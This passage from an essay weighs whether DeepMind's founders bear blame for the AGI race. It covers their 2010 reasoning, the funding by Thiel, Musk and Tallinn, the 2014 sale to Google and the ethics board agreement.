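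Even if all this is granted, the argument also assumes, without saying so, that a careful group can enter without drawing in others or making them hurry. If a careless group would otherwise build AGI with a 40% risk of disaster, and a careful group with a 10% risk joins in and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 25%. But if its arrival starts a race that raises its own risk to 30% and the careless group's to 60%, the overall risk becomes 45%, which is higher than if the careful group had stayed out. These figures are invented, but they show how much the argument depends on how other people react.

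The founders could reply that in 2010 they had little reason to expect imitators. Huxiu's essay describes people who worked on AGI outside universities at that time as almost freaks, and a group that most experts regard as cranks is unlikely to attract many followers. But DeepMind planned to succeed, and a visible success was the thing most likely to change people's minds about AGI. To avoid imitators, DeepMind would have had to keep its successes secret, but it needed to impress investors and recruit the best scientists in the world.

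Warning people about AGI could also attract competitors. A rich person who learns that AGI is possible, perhaps near, and disastrous in the wrong hands has a reason to build it first. A newcomer could make the founders' own argument, with DeepMind as the careless builder. Musk and Altman later reasoned about Google in much this way. The founders' plan required there to be only one group, but any group could use their argument to justify competing with the others. This is the plan's most serious fault, and the founders could have found it in 2010 by asking what someone as worried as they were, but less confident in DeepMind, would do.

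The argument also leaves out what else careful people could have done. One proposal in the same online discussion was that programmers should refuse to work on unsafe AGI, since employers needed them so badly. That would have had little effect in 2010, when hardly anyone was hiring people to build AGI. Legg and Hassabis could more realistically have worked on the theory of safe AI, or built small systems to study their faults. Either course would have left the lead to someone else, though, and if AGI was coming anyway, theorists with no laboratory might have had little influence on it. So the founders had a reasonable case for being close to the research, but a much weaker one for trying to be first.

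### Whether knowing the danger makes it worse

Founders who feared AGI might deserve more blame than founders who never considered the danger, because they knew what they were risking, or less, because they meant to reduce the risk.

Two hypothetical founders, Ruth and Martin, live in separate, identical worlds. Each starts an AGI company in 2010, hires the same people, publishes the same results and sells to the same buyer on the same terms. Each company sets off the same dangerous race. The only difference is that Ruth believes AGI might kill everyone, while Martin thinks it is no more dangerous than a better search engine.

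Ruth knowingly exposed other people to a terrible risk, and Martin did not. Criminal law often treats someone who disregards a known risk more severely than someone who carelessly fails to notice it. Martin may still be to blame, because he could have looked into the risk before starting. But most experts in 2010 would have told him not to worry, so his mistake is understandable.

In Ruth's defence, she was trying to make AGI safer. A surgeon also exposes people to a known risk of death, and knowing the risk doesn't count against the surgeon, because the operation is for the patient's good. But unlike a surgeon, who has the patient's consent and a record of similar operations, Ruth had asked nobody outside her company, and no one had ever tried her remedy.

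She also did exactly what Martin did. If her fear didn't change how she hired, published or sold, it is hard to see why her good intentions should count in her favour. She might answer that she planned to be cautious near the end, when it would matter, but the race took away her chance. That is a real defence only if she had good reason to expect the chance. Because she knew of the danger, she had a duty to ask whether her company might bring it about, which Martin did not. She is less to blame than he is if she asked and had sound reasons to think it would not, but more to blame if she accepted a comfortable argument without looking for its flaws.

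The argument was convenient for DeepMind's founders. Legg had worked on the theory of superintelligence for years, and Hassabis longed to use AGI for science, so both wanted to build it for reasons that had little to do with safety. People who conclude that they have a duty to do what they already want to do should check their reasoning especially carefully. The founders did act differently from Martin in some ways, most clearly by asking Google for an ethics board, and that counts in their favour to the extent that the board was a serious safeguard. But Legg had remarked on an arms race in 2011, so it is hard for him to claim that nobody could have foreseen one by the time of the sale. On balance, the founders' awareness of the risks makes them more responsible for the race than an ignorant founder would be, though it also makes their motives better.

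### Hassabis's wish to win

Hassabis's motives have drawn the most criticism. *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (2026), The Spectator's review of Mallaby's book, says the book centres on his hope of making DeepMind the first company to create AGI and on whether that is moral. In Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, Mallaby summed up what he called the classic criticism, that Hassabis is consumed by the wish to win and to be the one who gives AI to the world, and that this "messianic" streak distorts DeepMind's mission. Mallaby's book also reports that Hassabis identified with Ender Wiggin, the brilliant boy commander who decides a war with aliens in Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*.

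Some of the attacks are flimsy. According to Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), Musk at times regarded Hassabis as an "evil genius", on the evidence that Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*.

The charge of wanting to win deserves more attention because that wish gives someone in a race more reason to cut corners. In the race model's terms, someone who cared only about safety would have no enmity towards an equally careful rival and would be content to lose to one, while someone who must personally be first would have a great deal of enmity. The difference hardly shows in a plan for a single project with no competitors, because ambitious and cautious people would both build a strong team and try to get well ahead, but once a rival appears, ambition and caution can lead to opposite choices.

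Mallaby told Axios that such a drive is typical of successful founders. This explains how Hassabis built DeepMind, but it is no defence of trying to be first with a technology he thought might be catastrophic. A better defence is that he wanted a slower contest than the one he got. Huxiu's *当资本与政治争夺AI，谁有权决定它相信什么？* (2026) reports that he admitted today's fierce commercial competition departs from his original plan, under which he had hoped to weigh each step more carefully. He may also have sincerely doubted that any rival would be as careful as DeepMind, in which case he wanted to beat them partly for the sake of safety. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell that motive from a simple wish to win, and Hassabis may have found it hard too.

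## The early investors and what their money did

DeepMind's founders needed someone to pay for years of research with no product in sight. They found their first large investor at the Singularity Summit, an annual conference run by the institute where Yudkowsky worked.

### How the founders reached Peter Thiel

Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and ran the investment firm Founders Fund, sponsored the summit. Legg and Hassabis attended in August 2010. Huxiu likens the event to a gathering of religious believers. According to the Substack *Book review* of Mallaby's book, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel.

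TianPan.co (2026), a long summary of the same book, leaves Yudkowsky out of the story. In its account, Hassabis had about a minute with Thiel at a gathering at Thiel's house in California, in a room full of people pitching ideas. Hassabis had learned that Thiel played chess as a boy, so he talked about why chess is so rich instead of about business. He said a bishop and a knight are about equally useful, but each can do things the other can't. Thiel was intrigued and agreed to a proper meeting. Both accounts may be true, since Yudkowsky could have introduced the two men and Hassabis could then have won the meeting himself.

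The introduction may not have mattered much, because Hassabis was speaking at the summit and could perhaps have approached Thiel anyway. The summit, which people worried about AGI had created, mattered more. It brought founders who wanted to build AGI together with Thiel, who was already paying for a conference on the subject, in 2010, when few other investors would have listened.

### The three rounds

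Thiel invested £1.4 million, according to TianPan.co. Huxiu gives the sum as $2.3 million, about the same at early 2011 exchange rates, and reports that the money bought nearly half the company. Thiel wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley, but the founders talked him out of it. Luke Nosek, a partner at Founders Fund, joined the board.

Tallinn's fund joined in the second round, in the winter of 2011–12. Musk, whom Hassabis met through Thiel, invested $5 million. The shareholder list at the time of the sale supports that figure. Musk held 505,051 shares, which works out to almost exactly $9.90 a share.

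The third round nearly failed. The founders wanted to raise $65 million in a round led by Founders Fund, but Nosek called to say his partners no longer wanted to lead. Suleyman turned to Solina Chau of Horizons Ventures, which invests the private fortune of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing. DeepMind had earlier offered her $2.5 million of the round, less than she wanted. She now put in $13.6 million, Founders Fund contributed $9.2 million, and the round closed at just over $25 million.

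TianPan.co places this crisis in late 2013, while the LessWrong *Book review* says Thiel was losing interest by late 2012. The earlier date fits the filings better, because DeepMind was already issuing new shares in March 2013, though Companies House also records an issue on 2 December. The totals are less certain than the individual sums. Huxiu says DeepMind had raised $12 million by the end of the second round, which would bring the total to about $37 million after the third. TianPan.co puts it at more than $50 million.

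Pulse Nigeria's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* lists the main holdings among DeepMind's 16,406,358 shares at the time of the sale. The values below assume a price of $650 million and ignore any share options.

| Shareholder | Shares | Part of the company | Value at the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $178 million |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $136 million |
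| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $34 million |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $29 million |
| Elon Musk | 505,051 | 3.1% | $20 million |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 13,126 | 0.1% | $0.5 million |

Tallinn's stake of about 1% would have been worth about $6.5 million. Pulse Nigeria states that Thiel's fund owned more than all three founders. The fund owned more than any one of them, but less than the 30.7% they held together.

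A DeepMind spokesperson told the outlet that the founders had always held a majority on the board. But according to the filings, Hassabis was the only founder on the three-person board in 2011, so the other two directors could have outvoted him unless he had extra votes. The claim fits the period after January 2012 better, because by then Companies House had recorded the British director's departure, which left three founders and two investors on the board.

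### Why they invested

Thiel seems to have backed DeepMind mainly because so few others would. Huxiu says he did not believe in AGI but liked investments that went against the consensus. Shortform (2026), summarising an interview with Mallaby, gives much of the credit to Nosek, who championed the company when most people saw AI as a dead end. Thiel encouraged his partners to make such bets and gave them the freedom to.

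This motive could disappear as soon as AI became fashionable, and according to the LessWrong reviewer, it did. TianPan.co reports instead that the partners withdrew because they were uneasy about a company with no product and no plan to earn money. Neither account attributes their withdrawal to a belief that AGI was dangerous.

AI Business' *Elon Musk Invested in DeepMind to Keep an Eye on AI's Progress* (2017) reports that Musk told Vanity Fair he had bought shares in DeepMind to stay informed about how AI was advancing. He said this after helping to found a rival, so he may have made his motives sound better than they were. But his explanation fits what he wrote in November 2014, ten months after the sale. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of DeepMind* records that he commented publicly then on the threat from AI and the remarkable pace of progress in non-narrow AI.

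Tallinn, who had made a fortune from the internet telephone service Skype, has explained himself most fully. In March 2009 he spent four hours with Yudkowsky at a restaurant at San Francisco's airport, looking for holes in the argument that AI could destroy humanity, and found none. He later approached Hassabis at a conference, and their conversation led to the investment. In a 2023 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, he said that he invested in AI research companies "not to make money, but to have some kind of influence". But he didn't want to speed the companies up, he said, so he bought "just enough to have a voice".

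Chau's motive is harder to determine. Someone investing a billionaire's private money normally looks for profit, but TianPan.co describes her as more interested in the science than in plans for products. An investor's motive did not affect the return. Musk's shares were worth four times what he had paid. Founders Fund's stake was worth about fifteen times the two payments whose size is public, though the fund may have made others.

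### A company that might have failed

The first £1.4 million would have been hard to replace in 2010, but Huxiu reports that Hassabis had earned several million pounds from his games company, so he might have paid for a small start himself. Without Thiel, DeepMind would probably still have begun, but as a much smaller group. It would also have lacked a famous backer when it approached other investors.

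The case for the third round is stronger. DeepMind had about fifty researchers and no revenue, and without new money the founders would soon have had to lay people off or sell the company. The $25 million paid for the months in which the team finished the Atari paper, and it let the founders negotiate with Google while they still had money in the bank. If the round had failed, Google might have hired the best researchers one by one, or bought the company earlier and for less. The investors therefore had more influence on how strong DeepMind was in January 2014 than on whether its researchers kept working on AI.

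The money also let DeepMind bid against far larger companies. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Toronto, auctioned a company made up of little more than himself and two students, including Ilya Sutskever. Huxiu reports that DeepMind offered $10 million, nearly everything it had raised. Microsoft and the Chinese search company Baidu also bid, and Google won with $44 million.

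### What the investors learned

Raising money for AGI meant telling rich people that AGI was possible. The clearest example is Musk, who invested in DeepMind in 2012, soon after Hassabis gave him the warning that TIME recounts. Within weeks he was describing the company to his friend Larry Page, who had co-founded Google and was its chief executive at the time.

Hassabis's warning was also a pitch, because Musk already spent heavily on countering what he saw as threats to humanity's survival, and hearing about a new one was likely to interest him in the company working on it. A scientist with a university grant probably would not have had this conversation, since Hassabis met Musk through one investor while looking for others.

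Huxiu says that Page learned of Hassabis from Hinton, who thought very highly of him. Hinton worked for Google by then and appears on the list of DeepMind's shareholders. Page may also have heard about the company from Musk. He first met Hassabis at Musk's birthday party in 2013, where he suggested that DeepMind use Google's resources. Page and Musk disagreed sharply about the danger of AI. TianPan.co reports that Page regarded machine intelligence as humanity's natural successor, and Musk replied that he was "pro-human".

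The effect on Musk is easier to establish. He came to think that AGI was near and dangerous and that Page should not control it. He tried to stop the sale and then helped found OpenAI. In the race model's terms, DeepMind had turned a man with no team into a potential competitor with high enmity. The founders could have seen this risk without foreseeing OpenAI, because they were telling ambitious, very rich people that whoever controlled AGI might control the future.

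But this news also came from outside DeepMind. The auction shows that three very large companies were already competing for neural network researchers in 2012, because Hinton's team had won an image recognition contest. The companies could want these researchers without believing in AGI. DeepMind's fundraising added the idea that the same methods might lead to general intelligence, and that idea alarmed Musk.

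### Did the warnings advertise AGI?

Some people extend this criticism from DeepMind's founders to everyone who warned about AGI. On 3 February 2023 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted*, 2023). Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone respectable would discuss the subject, and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

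Altman was well placed to know why OpenAI began, but he had no part in DeepMind's early funding. He also had a reason to needle Yudkowsky, who had been blaming AI developers for putting everyone's life at risk. His claim about DeepMind still fits the story of the Singularity Summit. The superlative is much harder to accept, since other people did the research and paid for it.

The physicist and science writer Michael Nielsen has made a broader charge against effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find the ways of doing the most good. Alexander Berger, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, said in a 2021 interview that Nielsen thought one of the biggest effects of the movement's worries about AI had been to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI and to speed up progress. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right, or that the result was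 clearly bad, but he thought the movement had not properly faced the possibility.

Nielsen's charge goes too far as an explanation of why DeepMind exists. The movement took its name only in late 2011, more than a year after the company began. The charge is more plausible if it covers the older circle around Yudkowsky, but the founders already had their own reasons for wanting to build AGI. The warnings did help pay for DeepMind, through the summit where the founders met Thiel, Tallinn's conversation with Yudkowsky, and Musk's fear of what Hassabis had described.

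Defenders reply that the same warnings led to most of the early research on making AI safe. Tallinn helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in the United States, and by 2018 he had funded between ten and twenty organisations and projects. Huw Price, the philosopher who co-founded the Cambridge centre, had heard the arguments many times, but he began to take them seriously when he met someone with a practical record in software who believed them. Tallinn said in 2018 that people could now discuss AI safety publicly without becoming outcasts, and that the field had far more talent and money than when he joined it. At DeepMind, Legg led the work on AGI safety.

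This is a good reply to the claim that the warnings did only harm, but it doesn't show that they did more good than harm. Part of the charge is that the warnings left safety researchers with less of the time they need. The two effects also came from persuading somewhat different people. Persuading Price carried little risk because he had no means of building AGI, but persuading Musk was much riskier because he could pay for a laboratory. People who feared a race could reasonably have gone on publishing their arguments while being far more careful about using them to raise money.

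### Whether a small stake buys enough influence

Tallinn's strategy depended on getting more influence than his money would normally buy. In one way it worked, since his holding of about 1% came with a board seat. Unusually for an investor, he could also tell founders that he was investing his own money and had no boss, so he could give up profits if that did some good and would not push them into, say, a defence contract. An investor like that could protect a cautious founder from more impatient shareholders.

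He had another argument for investing. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) quotes him as saying, "I want to displace money that doesn't care". If a company will raise the same amount anyway, a worried investor who takes part of the round gains influence without speeding the company up. This works only while the company has more offers than it will accept. DeepMind's third round may have met that condition for a time, since Chau wanted a larger share than the founders would give her. Once Founders Fund gave up the lead, the round fell about $40 million short of its target, so any money invested increased the total available for AGI research.

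The investors also gave DeepMind credibility. TianPan.co reports that Suleyman, when people doubted DeepMind's independence, boasted that Thiel, Chau and Musk were "all billionaires, all backing us". He later admitted that this was a bluff, because they had never promised to fund a long fight to stay independent, but he could not have tried it without their names. A respected investor who holds only 1% of a company, and invested for the sake of safety, may still reassure other investors, who then put in far more.

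The formal influence Tallinn gained by investing in DeepMind lasted 25 months. He left the board at the sale, just as DeepMind gained access to Google's money and computers. Afterwards he had only his friendship with Hassabis, whom he still met on some of his visits to London. Musk's investment gave him information that made him more alarmed, but it did not make DeepMind safer, and his 3% holding gave him no power to prevent a sale he thought dangerous.

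By April 2023 Tallinn thought his approach had not worked. "Plan A failed", he told Semafor, after Anthropic and other laboratories he had funded declined to sign an open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful systems. He complained that people in the industry worried in private but avoided public steps to deal with the problem. Anthropic replied that its policy was not to sign petitions. The letter was a fair test of his influence, because he had helped to organise it and it asked for a pause of only six months.

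His verdict was on the whole strategy, not on DeepMind in particular. He had repeated that strategy on a larger scale by leading a $124 million investment in Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded partly because they wanted more attention paid to safety. He told Semafor he had been torn, because he welcomed a safety-minded company but also thought "this is proliferation". He still considered Anthropic the most careful laboratory he had seen, but he was not sure anyone should be building such systems. In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution that month, he said a race between American companies was "going to get us killed".

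A worried investor might have done better to set conditions before investing, such as a veto over any sale or a safety board that a new owner could not dissolve. DeepMind needed money badly enough in 2013 that it might have agreed. Tallinn and Musk each held too little to insist on such terms, but Founders Fund could have used its 27% to block changes to the company's constitution, which normally require 75% of shareholder votes in a British company. The fund's partners influenced DeepMind most by declining to lead the third round, which left the founders short of money and more willing to listen to Google.

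## The choice to sell to Google

The third funding round left DeepMind with enough money to keep its researchers working for a while, but Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google.

### Why Hassabis was ready to sell

At Musk's birthday party in June 2013, Larry Page suggested that DeepMind use Google's resources. According to Huxiu, Page argued that Hassabis's goal was to build AGI rather than a company. Page had spent fifteen years building Google, and if Hassabis tried to match it first, he would use up the career he wanted to spend on AGI.

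That is a good argument if a company is only a way to pay for research, but DeepMind's founders had also seen theirs as a way to control what they built. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), reports that Hassabis had always told employees DeepMind would stay independent, which he believed was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Page was offering to solve the money problem, but DeepMind would have to give up that independence.

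Hassabis was also tired of raising one round of money after another, and according to Huxiu he thought it silly to keep proving DeepMind's worth to investors. Thiel's growing reluctance disappointed him and made the next round harder, since new investors tend to ask why the old ones have stopped. The LessWrong *Book review* describes Hassabis as unenthusiastic about joining Google but resigned to giving up a good deal of control so he could get on with the science.

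He also had reason to worry about his staff. Metz and colleagues trace the decision to the 2012 auction of Hinton's company, which convinced Hassabis that he had no choice but to sell. Hinton's company sold for nearly $15 million for each of its three people. At that rate, DeepMind's third funding round would have paid for fewer than two researchers. Few scientists would fetch that much, but a large company could still easily afford to double or triple the salaries of DeepMind's best people. DeepMind did have some protection, because many of its recruits came from Europe, where Hodson notes the Californian companies were paying less attention, and because, he adds, Hassabis inspired unusual loyalty.

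Hassabis's own explanation for the sale stresses computing power. In an interview for Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), he said that joining Google would speed up progress towards AGI, mostly because Google had so much computing power. He was speaking twelve years after the sale, when everyone in the industry knew how much this mattered. But Legg had predicted in 2009 that the most promising AGI groups would need supercomputers, so the founders did not invent this reason afterwards. DeepMind needed the computing power more for future work than for its Atari program, which a small company could afford to train.

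### Staying independent

Hodson contradicts the claim that Hassabis had no choice. According to Hodson, Hassabis "didn't need to sell", because DeepMind had plenty of cash and Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, but Hassabis refused to be interviewed. Metz and colleagues interviewed more than 80 people, including Hassabis, for a much broader story.

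Both accounts could be right, because one is about the bank balance and the other is about wages. Suppose each researcher cost $250,000 a year, including equipment and rent. Fifty would cost $12.5 million a year, so $25 million would last two years. In January 2014 DeepMind was in no danger of closing, but it risked having to choose, within a year or two, between another difficult funding round and a smaller team, while richer companies made offers to its staff.

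The games plan looks weak. As a teenager Hassabis had written *Theme Park* for another company, and it sold 15 million copies. But his own studio, Elixir, spent years on an intricate political simulation that reviewers received coolly. Its other games flopped, and he closed it in 2005. A second studio would have had to do much better, and would have taken programmers and Hassabis's attention away from AGI.

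Whether DeepMind could stay independent also depended on how large it wanted to become. In 2017, under Google, it spent £200 million on staff alone, according to Hodson. The third round would have covered about a month of that. A group of fifty could perhaps have survived for years on modest funding rounds and some contract work, publishing good papers and studying how learning systems go wrong, but it could not have expected to reach AGI first. The founders ruled out staying small because of their ambition as much as their finances.

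Early backers had little reason to argue for patience. Hodson puts the return to Thiel and the other first investors at 5,000%.

### Facebook's higher offer

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, also wanted DeepMind. Metz and colleagues report that Google and Facebook were both pursuing the company by the end of 2012, about six months before Page's walk with Hassabis. Both dates can be right if the first approaches were tentative.

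Zuckerberg offered more money than Google. The *Book review* describes a higher price for the company, while Metz and colleagues describe a bigger payout to the founders. A bigger payout doesn't imply a higher price, because a buyer can pay founders more and other shareholders less. Nobody has published the terms. Facebook also had very large data centres, so computing power alone does not explain why Hassabis preferred Google.

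Accounts differ on why he refused, and the difference matters for blame. According to Metz and colleagues, the founders insisted on a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee any AGI, and Zuckerberg would not agree to these conditions. On this account, the founders gave up money for safety.

Huxiu, drawing on Hassabis's biography, describes a dinner at Zuckerberg's house. Zuckerberg was very enthusiastic about AGI, and Hassabis suspected opportunism. When Hassabis brought up virtual reality and 3D printing, Zuckerberg was just as enthusiastic, and Hassabis concluded that he did not really believe in AGI. This reason for refusing has much less to do with safety. An owner who ranked AGI alongside 3D printing would probably have spent less on it and hurried less, which someone afraid of a race might have welcomed, though he might also have been careless with it. Still, Hassabis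 was choosing the buyer who would push hardest towards AGI.

Both accounts can be true, and the first deserves a good deal of weight because Google accepted conditions that Facebook refused. But together they suggest that the founders wanted an owner that would handle AI safely and also help them build it quickly, and in 2013 the founders seem to have thought Google would do both.

### Musk's approach

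Musk made the last rival approach, after he heard of Google's plan at the end of 2013. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," he told Hassabis, according to Business Insider's *Musk once tried to stop Google's DeepMind acquisition in 2014* (2023), which summarises Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. Musk and Luke Nosek then tried to raise the money to buy DeepMind.

It is unclear how firm this offer was. Huxiu describes a proposal for Tesla or SpaceX to buy DeepMind and supply the computers and research money that Hassabis wanted, but Business Insider says the attempt never reached DeepMind's board. Since Nosek sat on that board, this must mean that the directors never had a formal bid to consider.

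Musk's funding was also doubtful. Tesla did not have a profitable year until long after the sale, and neither of his companies had computing resources like Google's. The *Book review* argues that it was questionable whether Musk could raise enough without Thiel's support, and that Hassabis chose Google mainly because its promise of computing power was credible. The reviewer also found conflicting evidence about which buyer would have given DeepMind more freedom.

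Musk's advantage on safety was that he shared the founders' fear of AGI, but that fear alone would not have made him a good owner of it. Metz and colleagues mention that Musk had an informal rule against investing in companies he did not run, and that he broke it for DeepMind. If he had bought the company, he would very likely have wanted to run it. In late 2017 he tried to take control of OpenAI and join it to Tesla. The founders could not have known in 2013 that he would do this, but his attempt makes it hard to argue now that he would have been a better buyer than Google.

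Musk's warning about Page is harder to dismiss. Page thought it acceptable for machines to succeed human beings, and a founder who feared AGI should have wanted to know that about a buyer. How much Hassabis knew depends partly on when Musk and Page quarrelled about this. Isaacson places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013, while Metz and colleagues place it at another birthday party in July 2015, eighteen months after the sale. The two men may well have argued more than once. Even if the later date is right, Musk had told Hassabis before the sale that Page was the wrong person to control AI. Hassabis had some excuse for discounting this, because Musk was trying to buy the company himself.

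### The bargaining and the price

DeepMind's founders bargained from a weaker position than Google knew. Huxiu reports that Hassabis had met Zuckerberg partly to improve his terms with Google, so Facebook's bid was useful even though he did not want to accept it. Suleyman's bluff about billionaire backers served the same purpose, because if Google believed it, it had to assume that DeepMind could continue without a sale.

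The founders' main strength in the negotiations was that Google wanted DeepMind's researchers, who could resign if they were unhappy with the deal. *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind* (Payne, 2014), published the day the news broke, quoted the news site Re/code, which called the deal largely a purchase of talent and said that Page had led it himself. Huxiu notes that Google often cared little whether the founders of a company it bought stayed on, but this time it was paying for Hassabis. He and his colleagues got permission to stay in London and run their own research, along with the ethics board and the ban on military use.

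Google has never confirmed what it paid. Re/code put the price at $400 million, and AFP's *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) gave a range of $400 million to $500 million the next day. Among later accounts, Fortune gives about $500 million, Hodson $600 million, and Metz and colleagues and The Spectator $650 million. The first figures may be lower partly because they left out payments, mentioned by Hodson, that staff could collect only if they stayed for several years. Some reports may also have confused currencies, since £400 million was worth about $660 million at the time. The $650 million figure is the best supported, because it appears both in the New York Times investigation and in accounts based on Mallaby's interviews.

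Google was buying talent, so the price is best measured per researcher. If Google paid $650 million for about fifty people, that was $13 million each, a little less per person than it had paid for Hinton and his two students. If it paid $400 million, that was $8 million each. Google bought a whole laboratory at close to the going rate per person for the most sought-after scientists in the field.

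Hassabis told Fortune that the founders knew they were "sort of underselling", and that he warned Page it might be Google's most important purchase ever. If he believed that in 2013, he had a reason to wait. DeepMind had published the Atari result only a month before the sale. Another year of results might have brought a higher price, or the same price with stronger conditions. But he would have had to keep his team together during that year, and Facebook had just opened a laboratory that was hiring the same kind of people.

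### What OpenAI and Anthropic show about 2013

Critics of the sale can point to two companies that raised enormous sums without selling themselves. The *Book review* draws on both to conclude that staying independent was "possible, but hard".

OpenAI's early years show how hard it was to fund an AI lab through donations. It began as a non-profit at the end of 2015, with famous founders and some of the best researchers in the field. Musk testified in 2026 that he had given it $38 million, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports. That is more than DeepMind's entire third round and over seven times what Musk had put into DeepMind, so a rich donor who was frightened enough could find this kind of money, but it was not enough. In a December 2018 email shown at the trial and covered in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires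 are terrified*, Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance against DeepMind and Google unless it found far greater resources. He had a motive to be gloomy, since he had already left OpenAI after failing to take it over, but OpenAI's managers had reached a similar view of its needs. By their account in The Citizen's *Elon Musk testifies Sam Altman was not 'honest' about OpenAI's nonprofit mission*, they created a profit-making arm to buy computing power and pay top scientists.

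Later funding for AI laboratories came largely from big technology companies like Google. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and another $10 billion in 2023. Anthropic took $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google. Unlike DeepMind, both laboratories kept their own boards and shareholders, which made them more independent, but they too relied on a large technology company for computers.

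The sale also helped bring about the two examples. According to Huxiu, before Microsoft invested in OpenAI, Microsoft's chief technology officer sent its chief executive a memo saying the company was far behind Google and DeepMind. If DeepMind had still been a small independent company, the memo would have been less alarming and Microsoft might have been slower to spend. In 2014, an independent DeepMind could not have counted on the billions that companies later spent partly to catch up with DeepMind under Google.

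DeepMind might have been able to make a deal like the one OpenAI later made with Microsoft. A large minority investment with a contract for computing power would have given the founders much of what they wanted from Google while leaving them in control. There is no sign that anyone offered this in 2013, when it would have been an unusual deal, or that the founders asked for it. But at least two giant companies were bidding against each other for DeepMind, so it was a good time to ask.

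The fourth premise of the case for blame, that the founders had a better option, therefore depends on what "better" means. If the aim was to stay independent, keep their best people and remain in the lead, they probably could not have done so for long on the money available in 2013. Selling was then reasonable, and Google was the most credible buyer. But the premise requires an option that would have left the world safer, even if DeepMind lost its lead. The founders could have stayed small for two years and waited, or used Google's eagerness to demand a minority investment. Neither was sure to work. If DeepMind had stayed small and then lost its researchers to Google one at a time, Google would have had the same talent without any conditions. So a critic can show that the founders had alternatives worth trying, but not that they passed over a clearly better one.

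### One competitor fewer, and a much richer one

A defender of the sale can also argue that it was good for safety in itself, because it put DeepMind and Google Brain under one owner. Google already had Hinton and his students. Of the founders' four options, only selling to Google reduced the number of separately owned groups. A sale to Facebook would have left it and Google competing with well-matched teams, and a sale to Musk would have given DeepMind an owner hostile to Google. In the race model's terms, the founders chose the option with the fewest teams and the largest lead.

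The benefit was smaller in practice because the two groups stayed separate until 2023. Hassabis told Fortune that Google combined them because the arrangement was getting complicated and even Google lacked the computing power for two leading projects.

Google's lead also alarmed Musk. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he recalled at the trial that Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI in 2015. He was exaggerating, since Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were all spending heavily.

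The opposite claim is that the sale gave AGI research a giant company's resources and its commercial motives. It clearly did bring the resources. DeepMind lost £282 million in 2017, far more than any investor had offered in 2013. It earned £54 million that year by billing other Alphabet companies for its services, so its parent was paying most of its costs.

Commercial pressure came later. Hodson found in 2019 that Google had not interfered much, and Axios credits the parent company's money with letting DeepMind's scientists do long-term research without worrying about revenue. During those years DeepMind developed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. An independent laboratory might have felt the pressure sooner. OpenAI, which projects losses of $14 billion for 2026, has been testing advertisements, while Hassabis said at Davos that he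 felt no immediate need to do the same.

But Google had a business to defend, and once chatbots threatened its search engine, DeepMind became part of the defence. Hassabis told Fortune in 2026 that he was proud of restoring a culture of taking calculated risks and "shipping things fast". Six months later he no longer ran the laboratory. In Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), the software executive Dan Shipper argued that Google needed to catch up in AI for programming, while Hassabis cared more about research that mattered less to competition then. Google did not attribute the change in leadership to delayed models. Even so, the founders had sold to Page, who shared their interest in AGI, and had no assurance that later managers would have the same priorities.

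The sale was more certain to give DeepMind extra resources than to leave it with fewer competitors for long, and the extra resources were also easier to foresee. A new company could enter the field and replace a lost competitor, but Google's money and computers were bound to speed DeepMind up, and Hassabis has said that was why he sold.

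## The ethics board and the later attempts to limit Google's control

Google accepted the founders' two conditions: a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology and an independent board to oversee any AGI. The founders would sit on the board with outside technologists and ethicists. The board met once, and the founders then spent years looking for another way to limit Google's power over them.

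### What the board could do

Most of what outsiders know about the board's powers comes from Hodson, whose source was an anonymous person familiar with the sale. In the year before the sale, DeepMind and Google signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which senior London barristers had drafted. It gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it was created, and prevented Google from taking over DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally. Hodson's source considered this solid legal protection. One of Google's negotiators also thought the terms reduced Google's control, which suggests that the concessions the founders won were more than symbolic.

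On this account, Google gave up control of the most valuable thing DeepMind might ever make. But the board's power over AGI began only once AGI existed, and there is no agreed definition of AGI. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, clearly did not qualify. A laboratory that improves its systems a little every month may never reach a clear point at which it has to hand them over to a board. The contract also covered only DeepMind's technology, so Google could have pursued AGI at Google Brain without consulting the board.

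It is also unclear who could have enforced the agreement. The founders had left DeepMind's board of directors at the sale, so if DeepMind was the other party to the contract, directors whom Google had chosen would have had to enforce it against Google. The barristers may have guarded against this, for example by having the founders sign in their own names, but neither company has published the text.

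The ban on military use was a simpler promise because it applied from the first day and did not depend on a definition of AGI.

### A secret safeguard

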